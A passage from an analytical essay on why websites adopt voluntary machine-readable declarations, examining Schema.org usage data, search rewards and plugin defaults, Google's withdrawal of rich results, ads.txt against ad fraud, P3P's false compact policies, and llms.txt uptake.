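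The 2024 extraction appears to be the latest. In April 2026 Bizer, who helps run the project, still directed researchers to it in a reply to Sulaiman's *Request* (2026), and wrote that the team had no capacity to publish additional subsets. Google and Schema.org have since started a monthly dataset, described in *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026). It gives the number of domains that use each term, in broad ranges such as 10,000 to 100,000. These can't be added up to get a total for Schema.org, because most sites use several terms. The counts also leave out sites that block Google's crawler and do not separate JSON-LD from the other formats, as PPC Land points out in *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data*.

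### Choosing a denominator

The largest figure for Schema.org is more than 45 million domains in 2024, with over 450 billion marked-up objects. This figure excludes other vocabularies, but it comes without a percentage or a description of the sample, so it doesn't show what share of the web used Schema.org. The entire Web Data Commons crawl for that year covered fewer domains, 37.4 million.

The share of domains that used Schema.org depends on how domains are counted. *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Common Crawl collected pages from 37.1 million domains that month, but that its map of links between sites contains 134.2 million. Netcraft's *July 2025 Web Server Survey* (2025), which contacts web servers directly, received responses from 280.9 million domains. Forty-five million is 34 percent of the domains in the link map and 16 percent of those in Netcraft's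 survey. These percentages are rough because the counts come from different years and Schema.org's use has probably grown since 2024. Netcraft also counts 1.28 billion "sites". Dividing 45 million domains by that number gives less than 4 percent, but the result is meaningless because one domain can host many sites.

The 16 percent happens to be close to Forrester's 17 percent, although the two have nothing to do with each other. A small invented web shows how this can happen. Suppose that 40 firms have registered 100 domains. Each firm has one working website, and the other 60 domains are empty. Sixteen of the websites have Schema.org markup on every page. Seven of those firms chose to add it, while at the other nine the website software did so and the marketing staff never noticed. Every website has 100 pages except for one large shop, which has 2,100 pages and uses markup. The rate of adoption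 could then be any of these:

- **By registered domain:** 16 of 100, or 16 percent
- **By firm, in a survey of marketing staff:** 7 of 40, or 17.5 percent
- **By active domain:** 16 of 40, or 40 percent
- **By page:** 3,600 of 6,000, or 60 percent

All four are correct. If the large shop removed its markup, the rate by page would fall from 60 to 25 percent, and the rate by active domain from 40 to 37.5 percent. If the firms gave up their 60 empty domains, the rate by registered domain would rise from 16 to 40 percent without anyone adding markup.

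### Whether most sites ignored Schema.org

By every available measure, most sites did not use Schema.org in its first few years. Only 3.1 percent of the domains in Common Crawl used it in 2013, and more than two-thirds of the pages in Guha and colleagues' sample lacked it in 2015. At the end of 2018, about 70 percent of the domains in Common Crawl had none of the types of structured data that Web Data Commons counts. It would therefore have been fair to say in 2016 that most sites were not using Schema.org, but the Forrester survey was poor evidence for that claim.

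Since then, the answer has depended on the measure. Most domains in Common Crawl still had no Schema.org markup in 2024, and the share without it is much larger among registered domains. By 2025, roughly half of the sites that people visit used it. W3Techs' figure of 55 percent for JSON-LD suggests that a majority of the sites it surveys now use Schema.org.

"Ignored" is also too strong a word for many of the sites without markup. The owner of an empty domain has nothing to describe, and a personal blog may have nothing that Google would show as a rich result. The best denominator for judging whether rewards worked would be the number of sites that stood to gain from them, such as shops with customer reviews, but none of these totals provides that number.

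## Which terms spread, and what happened when rewards ended

Google offers rich results for only a small part of Schema.org's vocabulary, so the rest can serve as a comparison. If rewards drove adoption, types that qualify for a rich result should be more common than types that don't. A type should also spread after Google introduces a rich result for it and decline after Google withdraws it. If website software drove most of the adoption, the most common types should be those that software can fill in without the owner's help.

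### The most common types

The monthly dataset that Google and Schema.org launched in June 2026 counts the domains that use each type. According to Schema.org's *About Usage Statistics*, counting pages or marked-up objects would have given too much weight to the biggest sites. PPC Land (2026) analysed the first release, which covers 958 types in May 2026.

| Domains using the type | Number of types | Examples |
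|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million | 12 | WebSite, Organization, SearchAction |
| 1 million to 10 million | 35 | Product, Review, FAQPage |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 39 | NewsArticle, HowTo |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 151 | Recipe, Physician, Dataset |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 236 | ClaimReview, DataCatalog |
| Fewer than 1,000 | 485 | PodcastSeason, CorrectionComment |

Only 47 types, about 5 percent, are on more than a million domains, and half of all types are on fewer than a thousand. Four of the 12 most widely used types are general-purpose (Thing, Person, Organization and ImageObject). The other eight are WebSite, WebPage, BreadcrumbList, ListItem, SearchAction, ReadAction, EntryPoint and PropertyValueSpecification.

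Several of these describe the website itself, not its subject matter. A BreadcrumbList is the trail of links that shows where a page sits within a site, and each link is a ListItem. SearchAction describes the site's search function. EntryPoint and PropertyValueSpecification can hold details such as the address a search goes to and the words the visitor types. Website software already has all this information because it builds the pages. Product and Review, which can put prices and stars in a search listing, are one range lower.

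PPC Land concludes that website platforms and plugins generate most of the structural markup. Part of its evidence is weak, because it treats the types WPHeader and WPFooter as signs of WordPress when they refer to the header and footer of any web page. The conclusion is still reasonable, since few people would write code by hand just to label a page as a web page.

However, structural types can also earn rewards. Google uses WebSite markup for the site names in its listings, and until November 2024 it used SearchAction to show a site's search box in the results. The ranking therefore fits both explanations. Software may have generated the markup, but its developers may have made it do so because Google rewarded the markup.

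### Adoption among sites that could use a type

Raw counts are especially misleading for specialised types. Recipe markup has earned rich results since before Schema.org existed, yet the type is on fewer than 100,000 domains. HowTo, which labels step-by-step instructions, is on more than 100,000, although Google stopped showing rich results for it in 2023. Recipe's count is probably lower because few websites publish recipes, not because rewards make a type less popular.

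Peeters, Brinkmann and Bizer (2024), in *The Web Data Commons Schema.org Table Corpora*, found usable recipe data on about 41,000 sites in a 2023 crawl. The adoption rate can't be calculated without a count of all recipe sites in the crawl. It would be 82 percent if there were 50,000 and 8 percent if there were 500,000. The recipe data was thorough, with 11 properties on average, compared with 5 for products.

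There is a rough estimate of how many sites could use ClaimReview, the type that labels fact-checks. In a reply to the University of Mannheim team's 2022 data release, Dan Brickley, one of Schema.org's developers, wrote that only a few hundred sites were likely to publish it, mostly professional fact-checkers. The team had found it on 236 domains. If "a few hundred" means 300 to 500, then 47 to 79 percent of the expected sites were using it, even though it is one of the vocabulary's rarer types. In Google's dataset, however, it appears on at least 1,000 domains. Either more sites check facts than Brickley thought, or some sites use the label for something else.

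Comparing properties within a type largely avoids the problem, because any site that marks up a job advertisement could also mark up the job's title, location or pay. Brinkmann and colleagues made this comparison for 2022:

| Type | Property | Share of sites with that type that used the property |
|---|---|---|
| JobPosting | Title | 97% |
| JobPosting | Employer | 94% |
| JobPosting | Location | 92% |
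| JobPosting | Base salary | 38% |
| JobPosting | Skills | 9% |
| Product | Name | 99% |
| Product | Offers | 86% |
| Product | Stock number (sku) | 61% |
| Product | Average rating | 16% |
| Product | Category | 12% |

Researchers found a clear correlation between the widely used properties and those that Google requires, and took this as support for the idea that publishers add markup to appear in Google's features. This is some of the best evidence that rewards encourage adoption. But Google requires basic facts that publishers might have included anyway, such as the title of a job advertisement, which readers need whether or not Google requires it.

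Stock numbers fit the software explanation better. Product snippets do not require them, yet 61 percent of sites with product markup included them, up from about 21 percent roughly five years earlier. Shop software usually stores a stock number for every item and can add it to the markup with no extra effort. Only 16 percent of sites included average ratings, which produce the stars that shops want. Software cannot supply ratings unless customers have left reviews.

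The figure for pay also suggests that including a field for a sensitive fact does not make publishers reveal it. Many employers leave the salary out of the advertisement, so there is nothing to mark up.

### New types between 2012 and 2014

Looking at change over time helps separate old habits from the effect of a reward. Meusel, Bizer and Paulheim (2015), in *A Web-scale Study of the Adoption and Evolution of the schema.org Vocabulary*, compared successive versions of the vocabulary with Common Crawl data from 2012, 2013 and 2014. The number of domains using Schema.org in Microdata, the only format their data cover, rose from 29,413 in 2012 to 399,139 in 2013 and 731,573 in 2014.

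To correct for differences in the size and coverage of the crawls, the researchers calculated a normalized usage increase:

```
                     N(2014) / (N(2013) + 1)
normalized increase = -----------------------
                        D(2014) / D(2013)
```

N is the number of domains using the type, and D is the number using any Schema.org Microdata. The extra 1 prevents division by zero for a type with no earlier users. A result of 1 means the type grew as fast as Schema.org as a whole. Meusel and colleagues counted a new type as successfully adopted if its result reached 1.05.

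Between 2013 and 2014, D grew by a factor of 731,573 / 399,139, or 1.83. WebSite went from 2 domains to 1,648. Dividing 1,648 by 3 gives 549.3, and dividing that by 1.83 gives about 300. Product grew from 56,537 domains to 89,683, a factor of 1.59, which becomes 0.87 after dividing by 1.83.

Types that grow rapidly from almost no domains get high scores, so a high score is a poor guide to how common a type became. Car, another new type, went from 0 domains to 76 and scored 41, while Product gained more than 33,000 domains and scored below 1.

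All seven of the types that Google was promoting for rich snippets scored below 1:

| Type | Domains in 2013 | Domains in 2014 | Growth | Normalized increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoObject | 4,516 | 7,424 | 64% | 0.90 |
| Product | 56,537 | 89,683 | 59% | 0.87 |
| Review | 13,143 | 20,115 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Article | 65,864 | 88,569 | 34% | 0.73 |
| Recipe | 6,025 | 7,593 | 26% | 0.69 |
| Event | 8,253 | 10,105 | 22% | 0.67 |
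| SoftwareApplication | 1,809 | 2,091 | 16% | 0.63 |

The rewarded types grew more slowly than Schema.org as a whole, but that doesn't necessarily mean rewards were ineffective. These types already had thousands of users in 2013, and a constant reward should keep a type common without necessarily making it grow faster every year. Many of the new domains may also have had no products, recipes or events to describe.

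The crawl itself may have contributed. The number of pages with Schema.org Microdata hardly changed between 2013 and 2014, while the number of domains almost doubled, so the average fell from about 546 pages per domain to 318. A crawler that fetches fewer pages from each shop is more likely to miss the ones with product markup, but it will still find labels that appear on every page.

In absolute terms, the promoted types did well. Even the least common, SoftwareApplication, was on more domains in 2014 than WebSite, the most common new type. Service, the next most common new type on the researchers' list, was on only 147 domains.

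Many new Schema.org types did not appear in the web crawls. Of 233 types added around the time of the 2012 crawl, 113 were missing from all three crawls. Of 62 in a later group, 23 were missing in 2014. The missing types included anatomical terms such as Nerve and Vein, which were part of a large medical vocabulary that few web pages needed. Others described actions such as making a booking. Schema.org's designers intended many of these for emails, which Common Crawl does not collect, so some types that looked unused may have been used there.

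### Google's search box and the WebSite type

The jump in WebSite markup came at about the same time as a new reward. Google's *An improved search box within the search results* (2014) announced on 5 September that people who searched for a company by name might see a more prominent search box under its listing. By default, the box led to Google results from the company's site, but it led to the site's own search page if the home page had WebSite markup with a SearchAction.

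A week later, Google (2014) reported an "enthusiastic uptick" in the markup. Site owners also had a defensive reason to add it. *Sitelinks Search Box* (2014), a post on the search-marketing blog Blind Five Year Old, warned that the new box could send people looking for a particular brand to its competitors unless the brand added the markup.

The new feature does not explain the whole jump that Meusel and colleagues measured, though. The search-box markup uses the property potentialAction, which went from 0 domains in 2013 to 783 in 2014. Even if all of those domains added it for the search box, the feature would explain less than half of the 1,648 domains with WebSite. The true share may be much lower, because only 11 domains used the SearchAction type itself. Website templates are a plausible cause of the rest. Meusel and colleagues noticed that markup for the parts of a website, including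 WebSite, was becoming more uniform, and attributed this to website software.

The study's data also did not include JSON-LD, so the study missed any effect on sites that used that format. The most important response to Google's announcement was in JSON-LD.

### How one developer's decision reached millions of sites

Yoast SEO is a widely used plugin that helps WordPress sites appear in search results. Its developers released version 1.6 on 11 September 2014, six days after Google's announcement, according to the page for *Sitelinks Search Box*, a smaller plugin with the same purpose. The new version generated the search-box markup in JSON-LD. In its release notes, Yoast described the feature as "Enabled by default", and site owners who did not want it had to switch it off with code.

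A shop running Yoast SEO therefore only had to install a routine update. The plugin already had the address of the shop's home page and the details of how its search worked, so it could write the markup itself. Every shop that installed the update got the same markup, and a crawler would count each one as an adopter even if its owner had never heard of Schema.org.

In this case, a search reward clearly motivated the developers, who wrote in the release notes that the new code "could have some cool results". In the same update, they deleted the plugin's code for rel=author, a label that identified an article's author, because Google had stopped supporting it. The developers added markup when a reward appeared and removed it when a reward ended, so site owners did not have to make either decision.

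Other website software also added markup automatically. Drupal could label its pages with Schema.org terms from version 7, according to Meusel and colleagues. The Web Almanac found in 2022 that the most common type in RDFa was still foaf:image, on 0.81 percent of mobile home pages. This term comes from FOAF, a vocabulary for describing people that Google chose not to use when it launched rich snippets. The Web Almanac says RDFa is most common on older website software, so most of these labels are probably defaults that the owners never chose. Software can evidently keep markup in use without a search reward, but in this case on less than 1 percent of pages.

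Chris Green, who co-wrote the Web Almanac's 2025 chapter on search, told Search Engine Journal that the influence of platforms such as Shopify and Wix had surprised him. He thinks individual search specialists have little effect on the web as a whole, and that anyone who wants to change it should try to persuade WordPress, Wix or Shopify. He was speaking about technical search practices in general, but markup is a good example.

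Defaults also affect how we should read the 2026 usage data. Schema.org hopes toolmakers will use the figures to improve their plugins and focus on the most popular terms, but plugins are one reason those terms are popular. A developer who sees SearchAction on more than 10 million domains may keep generating it, and next month's count will then include the developer's own users. Defaults also spread mistakes, because an error in a template appears on every page the template produces.

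For at least some markup, therefore, a few developers adopted it because of a reward, and their software then added it by default to sites whose owners had no particular interest in it. This worked best for facts the software already held, such as a page's title or a product's stock number. An AI hosting platform could likewise fill in a model's file size and upload date, but the model's developer would have to supply the sources of the training data.

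Some types of markup depended more on publishers choosing to add them. Between 2017 and 2024, the number of websites with JobPosting markup rose ninefold, from 7,000 to 63,000, while the number with Product markup rose less than sixfold, according to Brinkmann. Employers and recruitment sites have an obvious reason to use job markup, because it puts their vacancies into Google's job search. But recruitment software can also generate the markup, and the figures do not show how many of the 63,000 sites chose to add it.

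### What happened when Google withdrew rewards

Since 2023 Google has removed several kinds of rich result, starting with FAQ and HowTo, which gives us a set of natural experiments. Google had introduced both in 2019, and the FAQ version was unusually attractive to sites because their questions and answers could fill a large part of the results page. But a history of the feature by PPC Land (2026) describes an early case in which more people saw a marketing agency's client in the results but fewer clicked, because they had already read the answer. The agency responded by putting links inside the answers. Other sites added FAQs that didn't answer questions anyone had asked, mainly to take up space in the results.

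In August 2023, Google's *Changes to HowTo and FAQ rich results* (2023) announced that Google would regularly show FAQ results only for well-known, authoritative government and health websites, and HowTo results only on desktop. Google said it wanted a cleaner and more consistent results page. In September, it removed HowTo results from desktop too.

Google next removed the sitelinks search box, worldwide from 21 November 2024, saying that people were using it less (*Farewell, Sitelinks Search Box*, 2024). In June 2025, it announced the end of seven more features (Google, 2025): Vehicle Listing, Claim Review, Special Announcement, Estimated Salary, Book Actions, Course Info and Learning Video. It said that they were not commonly used in search and no longer added much for users. Vehicle Listing was the markup that had no clear effect in SearchPilot's test. Google had introduced Vehicle Listing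 and Course Info only in 2023 or 2024, so publishers who added either one had about two years at most to benefit.

Google dropped support for more structured data types later in 2025, but told Search Engine Roundtable that it was not ending rich results altogether (*Google Drops Support For More Structured Data Types & Search Features*). On 7 May 2026 it stopped showing FAQ results even for government and health sites. Google did not explain this last step, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Drops FAQ Rich Results From Search* (2026).

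The before-and-after figures below combine data from the Web Almanac, the University of Mannheim and Google's 2026 dataset.

| Type | End of the reward | Use before | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| HowTo | August to September 2023 | Under 1% of pages | Under 1% of pages in 2024; 100,000 to 1 million domains in May 2026 |
| FAQPage | August 2023 for most sites; May 2026 for all | 0.2% of desktop pages in 2022 | 0.6% of desktop pages in 2024; 1 to 10 million domains in May 2026 |
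| SearchAction | November 2024 | One of the common navigation types in October 2024 | More than 10 million domains in May 2026 |
| ClaimReview | From June 2025 | 236 domains in October 2022 (JSON-LD only) | 1,000 to 10,000 domains in May 2026 |

None of the four shows a collapse. FAQPage's increase is the most striking, and the Web Almanac suggests that site owners may see value in the markup beyond rich results. But the increase does not show that the markup kept spreading without a reward, because sites could still earn FAQ results for much of the time between the 2022 and 2024 measurements, and the growth may have come before the change. In addition, the 2022 figure covers only home pages. If the 2024 figure includes inner pages, where sites are more likely to put their FAQs, some of the increase would come from the change in method.

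The domain counts are hard to compare because Google's crawl is larger than Common Crawl. In 2022, the University of Mannheim team found FAQPage in JSON-LD on 187,102 of about 34 million domains, or 0.55 percent. At that rate, Google would have to crawl about 180 million domains to find a million with FAQPage, the bottom of the range it reported in 2026. Google may crawl that many, and it also looks at more pages per site and counts formats other than JSON-LD. The figures make a steep fall in FAQPage unlikely, but they are consistent with anything from a modest decline to strong growth.

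The 2026 dataset came 18 months after Google removed the search box that used SearchAction markup. The Web Almanac had expected use of the markup to fall. It may have fallen, because a drop from 20 million domains to 11 million would leave it in the same range. Still, SearchAction remains one of the 12 most widespread types in the vocabulary, even though Google no longer rewards its use.

The May 2026 figure for FAQPage shows how common the markup was almost three years after most sites lost the reward, but it came too early to show any effect from the final removal that month. The ClaimReview figure is also somewhat early, because less than a year had passed since Google's announcement.

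This persistence doesn't mean that the rewards were unimportant. Google told site owners that they could leave the old markup in place because it would cause no problems in search. Removing it would take work and bring no benefit, so even a publisher who had added FAQ markup only for the rich result had good reason to do nothing. If software had added the markup by default, the owner might not have known it was there. A better test would be whether websites created after a reward is withdrawn add the markup, and whether plugins still generate it for them. The usage dataset can't be used for this test because it doesn't distinguish new sites from old ones.

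Old markup can also become inaccurate without anyone noticing. A shop has a reason to correct a wrong price in its search listing, but much less reason to check an FAQ label that no longer appears anywhere. The number of domains using a type is therefore weak evidence that publishers still maintain it.

Google described the seven features it dropped in 2025 as little used, but it also withdrew FAQ results, even though FAQ markup was among the most widely implemented types. PPC Land attributes the FAQ restrictions to abuse, although Google said only that it wanted a cleaner results page. If PPC Land is right, the reward attracted so much low-quality markup that it became less useful to Google, and publishers can lose a reward through overuse as well as low use.

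### Markup and AI answers

Some publishers now hope markup will bring a different reward, a mention in AI-written answers. Google's AI Overviews summarise information above the ordinary search results, and its AI Mode answers questions in a conversation. Marketers call trying to appear in these answers generative engine optimisation, and by May 2026 many of them were recommending FAQ markup for it. Lily Ray, a search specialist who had written early guides to FAQ markup, found about 168,000 search results that covered both the markup and generative engine optimisation. Many of the pages described the markup as critical.

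Google appears to disagree. Glenn Gabe, another search consultant, replied to Ray that Google had made clear that FAQ markup was "not important for ranking" in its AI features. Ray speculated that Google might even have removed FAQ results because so many sites were using the same technique to influence AI answers, but Google gave no reason. PPC Land points out that removing a visible search feature does not settle whether the AI systems read the markup.

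Microsoft's position may be more favourable. The Web Almanac stated in 2024 that Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI search service, and Google's AI Overviews both used structured data to give accurate and detailed answers, but it acknowledged that the effect on AI search was hard to assess. Its examples were mostly answers that listed local restaurants on a map. Such answers can draw on Google Maps, Bing Maps or a large review site such as TripAdvisor, so they do not show that a restaurant benefited from the markup on its own website.

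A convincing test would resemble SearchPilot's experiments on ordinary search traffic but measure how often AI systems cite pages with and without the added markup. The public argument over FAQ markup has instead relied on professional advice and guesses about Google's motives. The effect may well be small, since a language model can recognise a question and its answer without a label. Markup could be more useful for facts that are easy to confuse, such as which of several prices is current.

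For now, the expectation of a reward may be enough to keep the markup in place. Yoast tells potential users that its Schema.org features will "improve how search engines and AI systems understand your site". Its plugin handles much of the technical work automatically, so site owners can use the markup without deciding whether that claim is true.

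## Three other voluntary declarations: ads.txt, P3P and llms.txt

Rewards and software defaults often worked together to spread Schema.org, which makes their effects hard to separate. Website owners faced quite different incentives for publishing three other kinds of machine-readable declaration. Google announced that its advertising buyers would avoid any seller not listed in a site's ads.txt file. Internet Explorer blocked some cookies without a P3P privacy code. No major AI company has promised publishers anything for an llms.txt file, a guide to a website for language models.

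### ads.txt and the threat of lost sales

Many websites sell their advertising space through automated auctions. When someone opens a page, an ad exchange invites bids from buying platforms, which represent advertisers. Until 2017 these platforms could not tell which exchanges a site had authorised to sell its space. A fraudster could claim to sell space on CNN, charge CNN's prices, and then show the ads on a worthless site or not show them at all. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (Bashir, Arshad and colleagues) cites an operation called Methbot that imitated more than 6,000 well-known sites and took in $5 million a day.

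The IAB Tech Lab, part of a trade association for online advertising, introduced ads.txt in May 2017 to prevent this kind of fraud. A publisher lists its authorised sellers in a text file at a fixed address on its website. A newspaper's file might contain these two lines:

```
exchange-one.example, 48210, DIRECT
exchange-two.example, 7713, RESELLER
```

Each line gives the seller's web address and the newspaper's account number with that seller. DIRECT means the newspaper controls the account, and RESELLER means another company manages it. Exchanges are supposed to reject ad space they have no authority to sell, and buying platforms to check the list before they buy.

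If a site has no ads.txt file, buyers can't check the seller, but they may still buy. An empty file, such as the one YouTube published, means that nobody may sell the site's ad space through an exchange.

Ads.txt spread quickly in the autumn of 2017. Pixalate, a company that monitors ad fraud, counted the file on about 3,500 sites in September and more than 90,000 by November. *State of Ads.txt Adoption* (2017), a post on the trade site Ad Ops Insider, looked only at popular sites that sold advertising. It found the file on 248 of 1,930 sites (12.8 percent) in September and on 44 percent by 1 November, and attributed the increase mainly to Google.

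The dates partly support this. In September, Google announced that its buying platform would stop buying from sellers that a site had left out of its ads.txt file. The change took effect at the end of October, after much of the increase had already happened, so publishers were responding mostly to the announcement rather than to lost sales.

Google's rule also applied only to sites that had a file. A newspaper without one could go on selling as before, but one that published a file and left out one of its exchanges would lose Google's purchases through that exchange. By itself, the rule gave publishers a reason not to publish a file. Those who published one because of Google probably expected buyers to become stricter, or wanted to be ready if they did.

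Ads.txt may also have spread for other reasons. Spoofing diverted advertisers' money from real publishers, so publishers had a reason to fight it whatever Google did. The file was also easy to produce, since a publisher already knows which companies sell its space. Pixalate's count rose about 26-fold while the share of popular sites with the file only a little more than tripled, so either many small sites joined at once or Pixalate checked more of them.

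Small sites could adopt ads.txt immediately if another company wrote the file for them. Bashir and colleagues found 233 sites sharing a file from the advertising manager AdThrive, 198 sharing one from its competitor, Mediavine, and 178 sharing one from the blogging service LiveJournal. These groups are small compared with the roughly 20,000 adopters among the 100,000 most popular sites, so software defaults explain little of the adoption there. They may explain more among smaller sites.

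Adoption kept growing, but more slowly. Google later said that by December 2018 buying platforms on its exchange would, by default, buy only space they could verify through ads.txt. Among popular sites that sold space by auction, the share with a file rose from 46.6 percent in April 2018 to 62.3 percent a year later, according to Bashir and colleagues. Even then, 41 percent of the sites selling through Google's exchange had no file, so publishers could still sell there without one. Adoption was highest where advertising space was most valuable, reaching 87 percent among auction-selling sites in the top 1,000.

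Two other counts confirm that ads.txt became common. Olejnik's *Enhancing user transparency in online ads ecosystem with site self-disclosures* reports a 178-fold rise, to 18.1 percent of the 100,000 most popular sites. Pixalate (2020) reported more than 1.2 million domains with the file. Adoption among the top 1,000 sites has since levelled off, at 44.2 percent in January 2020 and 42.4 percent in January 2026. These percentages are of all sites, including those that sell no advertising and so have no use for the file.

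The number of mobile apps with app-ads.txt, the app version of the file, rose from 3,308 at the end of March 2019 to 9,154 at the end of June and 111,875 at the end of September, according to Pixalate's *Over 182k apps now have app-ads.txt* (2020). The trade publication Digiday reported that advertising companies had not yet taken action against apps without the file, but planned to do so. Here too, the prospect of enforcement seems to have been enough to drive adoption, although a new format can also grow quickly because it starts from almost nothing.

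About 10 percent of publishers' ads.txt files had at least one line that broke the format. Bashir and colleagues collected 2,381 different seller addresses from the files, and more than half did not exist. Some were misspellings, such as rubicnproject.com for rubiconproject.com. A single typing error in one file adds an address to the count, so the share of addresses that did not exist is much higher than the share of lines that were wrong.

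A more useful measure of accuracy is whether a site's ads came through the sellers on its list. In April 2018, every observed sale went through a listed seller for 46 percent of publishers. By April 2019, that share had risen to 77 percent. The exceptions could be unauthorised sales, or legitimate ones through a seller that the publisher had forgotten to list. The researchers could not measure the effect on fraud. They tried to become a publisher and run an experiment, but every exchange they approached wanted a site with millions of visitors.

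These files have two safeguards that P3P lacked. Publishers have a good reason to correct them, because they can lose money if they omit or misspell a genuine seller, and an exchange can check the account number on each line against its own records.

### P3P and the reward for a false answer

The World Wide Web Consortium published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002. P3P let a site write its privacy policy in a fixed vocabulary and a browser compare that policy with the visitor's preferences. According to Digiday, the designers first hoped that browsers and sites would negotiate automatically over what information a visitor gave in return for content, but they settled for a machine-readable policy.

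Sites could also send a compact policy, a short version that covered only cookies. A cookie is a small piece of data that a site stores in a visitor's browser, often to recognise the visitor later. The compact policy was a string of codes, mostly three letters long. For example, TEL meant the site used the data for telephone marketing, and IND meant it might keep the data indefinitely.

Internet Explorer versions 6, 7 and 8 used these codes to decide which cookies to accept. The decision mattered most for third-party cookies, which come from another company with content on the page. Suppose the kettle shop's page carries an advertisement from a network that collects personal information and gives visitors no choice about it. Under the browser's default settings, the network had three options:

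- **Send no code:** Internet Explorer rejected the cookie.
- **Send an accurate code:** Internet Explorer rejected the cookie.
- **Send a false code that described better practices:** Internet Explorer accepted the cookie.

The browser could not check whether a code was true. It also did not check whether the code was complete, because it looked only for combinations of terms it treated as unacceptable and ignored terms it did not recognise.

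Some people noticed this loophole before the standard was final. In January 2002, Cranor (2002) objected on a mailing list to a proposed code that would pass Internet Explorer's filter but include an extra term meaning, in effect, "just kidding". She wrote that the trick clearly violated the specification and that many people thought US regulators would consider it deceptive. Cranor had been on the steering group for P3P's specifications, according to *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010), a report from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

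Eight years later, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, measured how common bad codes had become. They started with 55,636 web addresses, mostly from a search engine that had been collecting P3P policies since 2005. They added the 100 most-visited sites, sites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe, and a group of advertising networks. In August 2010 their crawler obtained compact policies from 33,139 of them.

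Software then checked each policy for terms that did not exist in P3P, for missing terms, and for contradictions. For example, some sites might claim to hold no data that could identify a visitor but also declare that they collected email addresses.

| Group | Sites with a compact policy | Policies with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| All addresses | 33,139 | 11,176 (34%) |
| 100 most-visited sites | 48 | 21 (44%) |
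| Sites with a TRUSTe seal | 391 | 134 (34%) |
| Advertising networks | 11 | 1 (9%) |

The sample was not random, and a few companies that hosted many sites repeated the same errors on all of them. Counting each distinct policy only once per domain lowers the error rate to 24 percent. But the software could find only errors in the code, not false statements in a well-formed policy, so Leon and colleagues treated their figures as a lower bound.

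Some errors were innocent, such as writing OPT for OTP, but others were hard to explain as mistakes. Amazon's entire policy was the made-up term AMZN. Facebook's was HONK in 2009, and by 2010 it contained two real terms that revealed nothing about what the site did with data. With its default settings, Internet Explorer would have accepted about 98 percent of the faulty policies.

Thousands of sites had copied their codes from advice pages. Microsoft's support site recommended "CAO PSA OUR" to fix a problem with cookies in framed pages, although this code lacked required terms. That code appeared 2,756 times and made up almost a quarter of the faulty policies. A blog post on technical publisher O'Reilly's site offered another code that would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". This one appeared 4,360 times and contained none of the errors the software could detect.

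The researchers checked 30 sites with the O'Reilly code by hand. They found no privacy policy on 15 of them, and none of the policies on the other 15 properly matched the code. If the code was wrong on every site that copied it, the share of faulty or false policies in the whole sample would rise from 34 to 47 percent.

Leon and colleagues concluded that most of the errors came from people who wanted to avoid the cookie filter and gave no thought to accuracy. The prospect of avoiding the filter did encourage adoption. A 2003 study found P3P on about 10 percent of 5,739 websites, and by 2010 almost half of the 100 most-visited sites sent a compact policy, though the samples are too different to show a growth rate. But most sites with a compact policy did only what Internet Explorer required. Just 21 percent also published the full policy that the standard required.

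The researchers expected fewer errors if Internet Explorer treated malformed codes as unacceptable, but warned that publishers might then make errors that were harder to detect. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, so false statements could in theory be penalized, but by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission had not acted against anyone over a deceptive machine-readable policy.

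P3P faded mainly because too few programs used it. Browsers did not adopt it widely, apart from limited support in Internet Explorer and Mozilla, and Digiday pointed out that this gave sites little reason to adopt it. The false codes probably discouraged browser makers further, since they had nothing to gain from showing users information that was so often wrong. The World Wide Web Consortium declared the standard obsolete in 2018.

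P3P is a worrying precedent for training-data disclosures. A model-hosting platform could easily check that a developer had filled in every field, but would find it much harder to check that the list of sources was complete. If the platform favoured models with reassuring answers, developers with something to hide would have the strongest reason to answer falsely. Rewarding any complete answer, favourable or not, would weaken that incentive, but developers would still face the legal risk of telling the truth.

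### llms.txt and the hope of a reward

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed llms.txt in September 2024. The file sits at a fixed address on a site and is written in Markdown, a simple way of formatting text. It contains a title, a short summary and an annotated list of links to important pages. A language model can use it to navigate the site without processing every page. According to the software vendor Publive, an August 2026 revision of the proposal describes the file as a small guide that AI agents can view or search before following the links.

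It is easy to confuse llms.txt with robots.txt, which site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. An llms.txt file contains no permissions or prohibitions. No AI company has to read it, and there is no known penalty for sites without one.

Estimates of llms.txt uptake vary even more than those for Schema.org. HTTP Archive's *Generative AI* covers sites that Chrome users visit. PPC Land (2026) reports that Originality.ai's tracking found the file on 4,088 sites in June 2025 and 36,120 in May 2026. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) covers customers of the marketing-software company Ahrefs. The other two figures come from Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) and Rankability's *llms.txt Adoption Research Report* (2026).

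| Date | Share with llms.txt | Sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.1% | Sites that Chrome users visit | HTTP Archive |
| May 2026 | About 1.2% at most | More than 3 million websites | PPC Land |
| May 2026 | 28% | 137,210 domains that use Ahrefs' analytics | Linehan |
| July 2026 | 11.7% | 4.9 million hosts that Common Crawl can reach | Common Crawl |
| September 2026 | 8.3% | The 10,000 most popular domains | Rankability |

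Ahrefs' customers care more than most site owners about appearing in search results, and Linehan treats 28 percent as an upper bound. Rankability's figure is probably too low, because 42 percent of its checks were inconclusive and it counted those domains as non-adopters. Among the domains it could check, 14 percent had the file. Common Crawl's 11.7 percent is the best estimate for ordinary working sites, since it comes from a large, mostly random sample. The file has clearly spread since 2025, but how fast is uncertain because the samples changed.

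Much of this uptake came from software. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 files and traced 68 percent to templates. The website builder Wix produced 41 percent, and the WordPress plugin All in One SEO another 13 percent. In the previous year's Web Almanac data, All in One SEO had accounted for almost 40 percent. The domain company GoDaddy also puts the file on domains with no real website, to tell language models that the domain is for sale.

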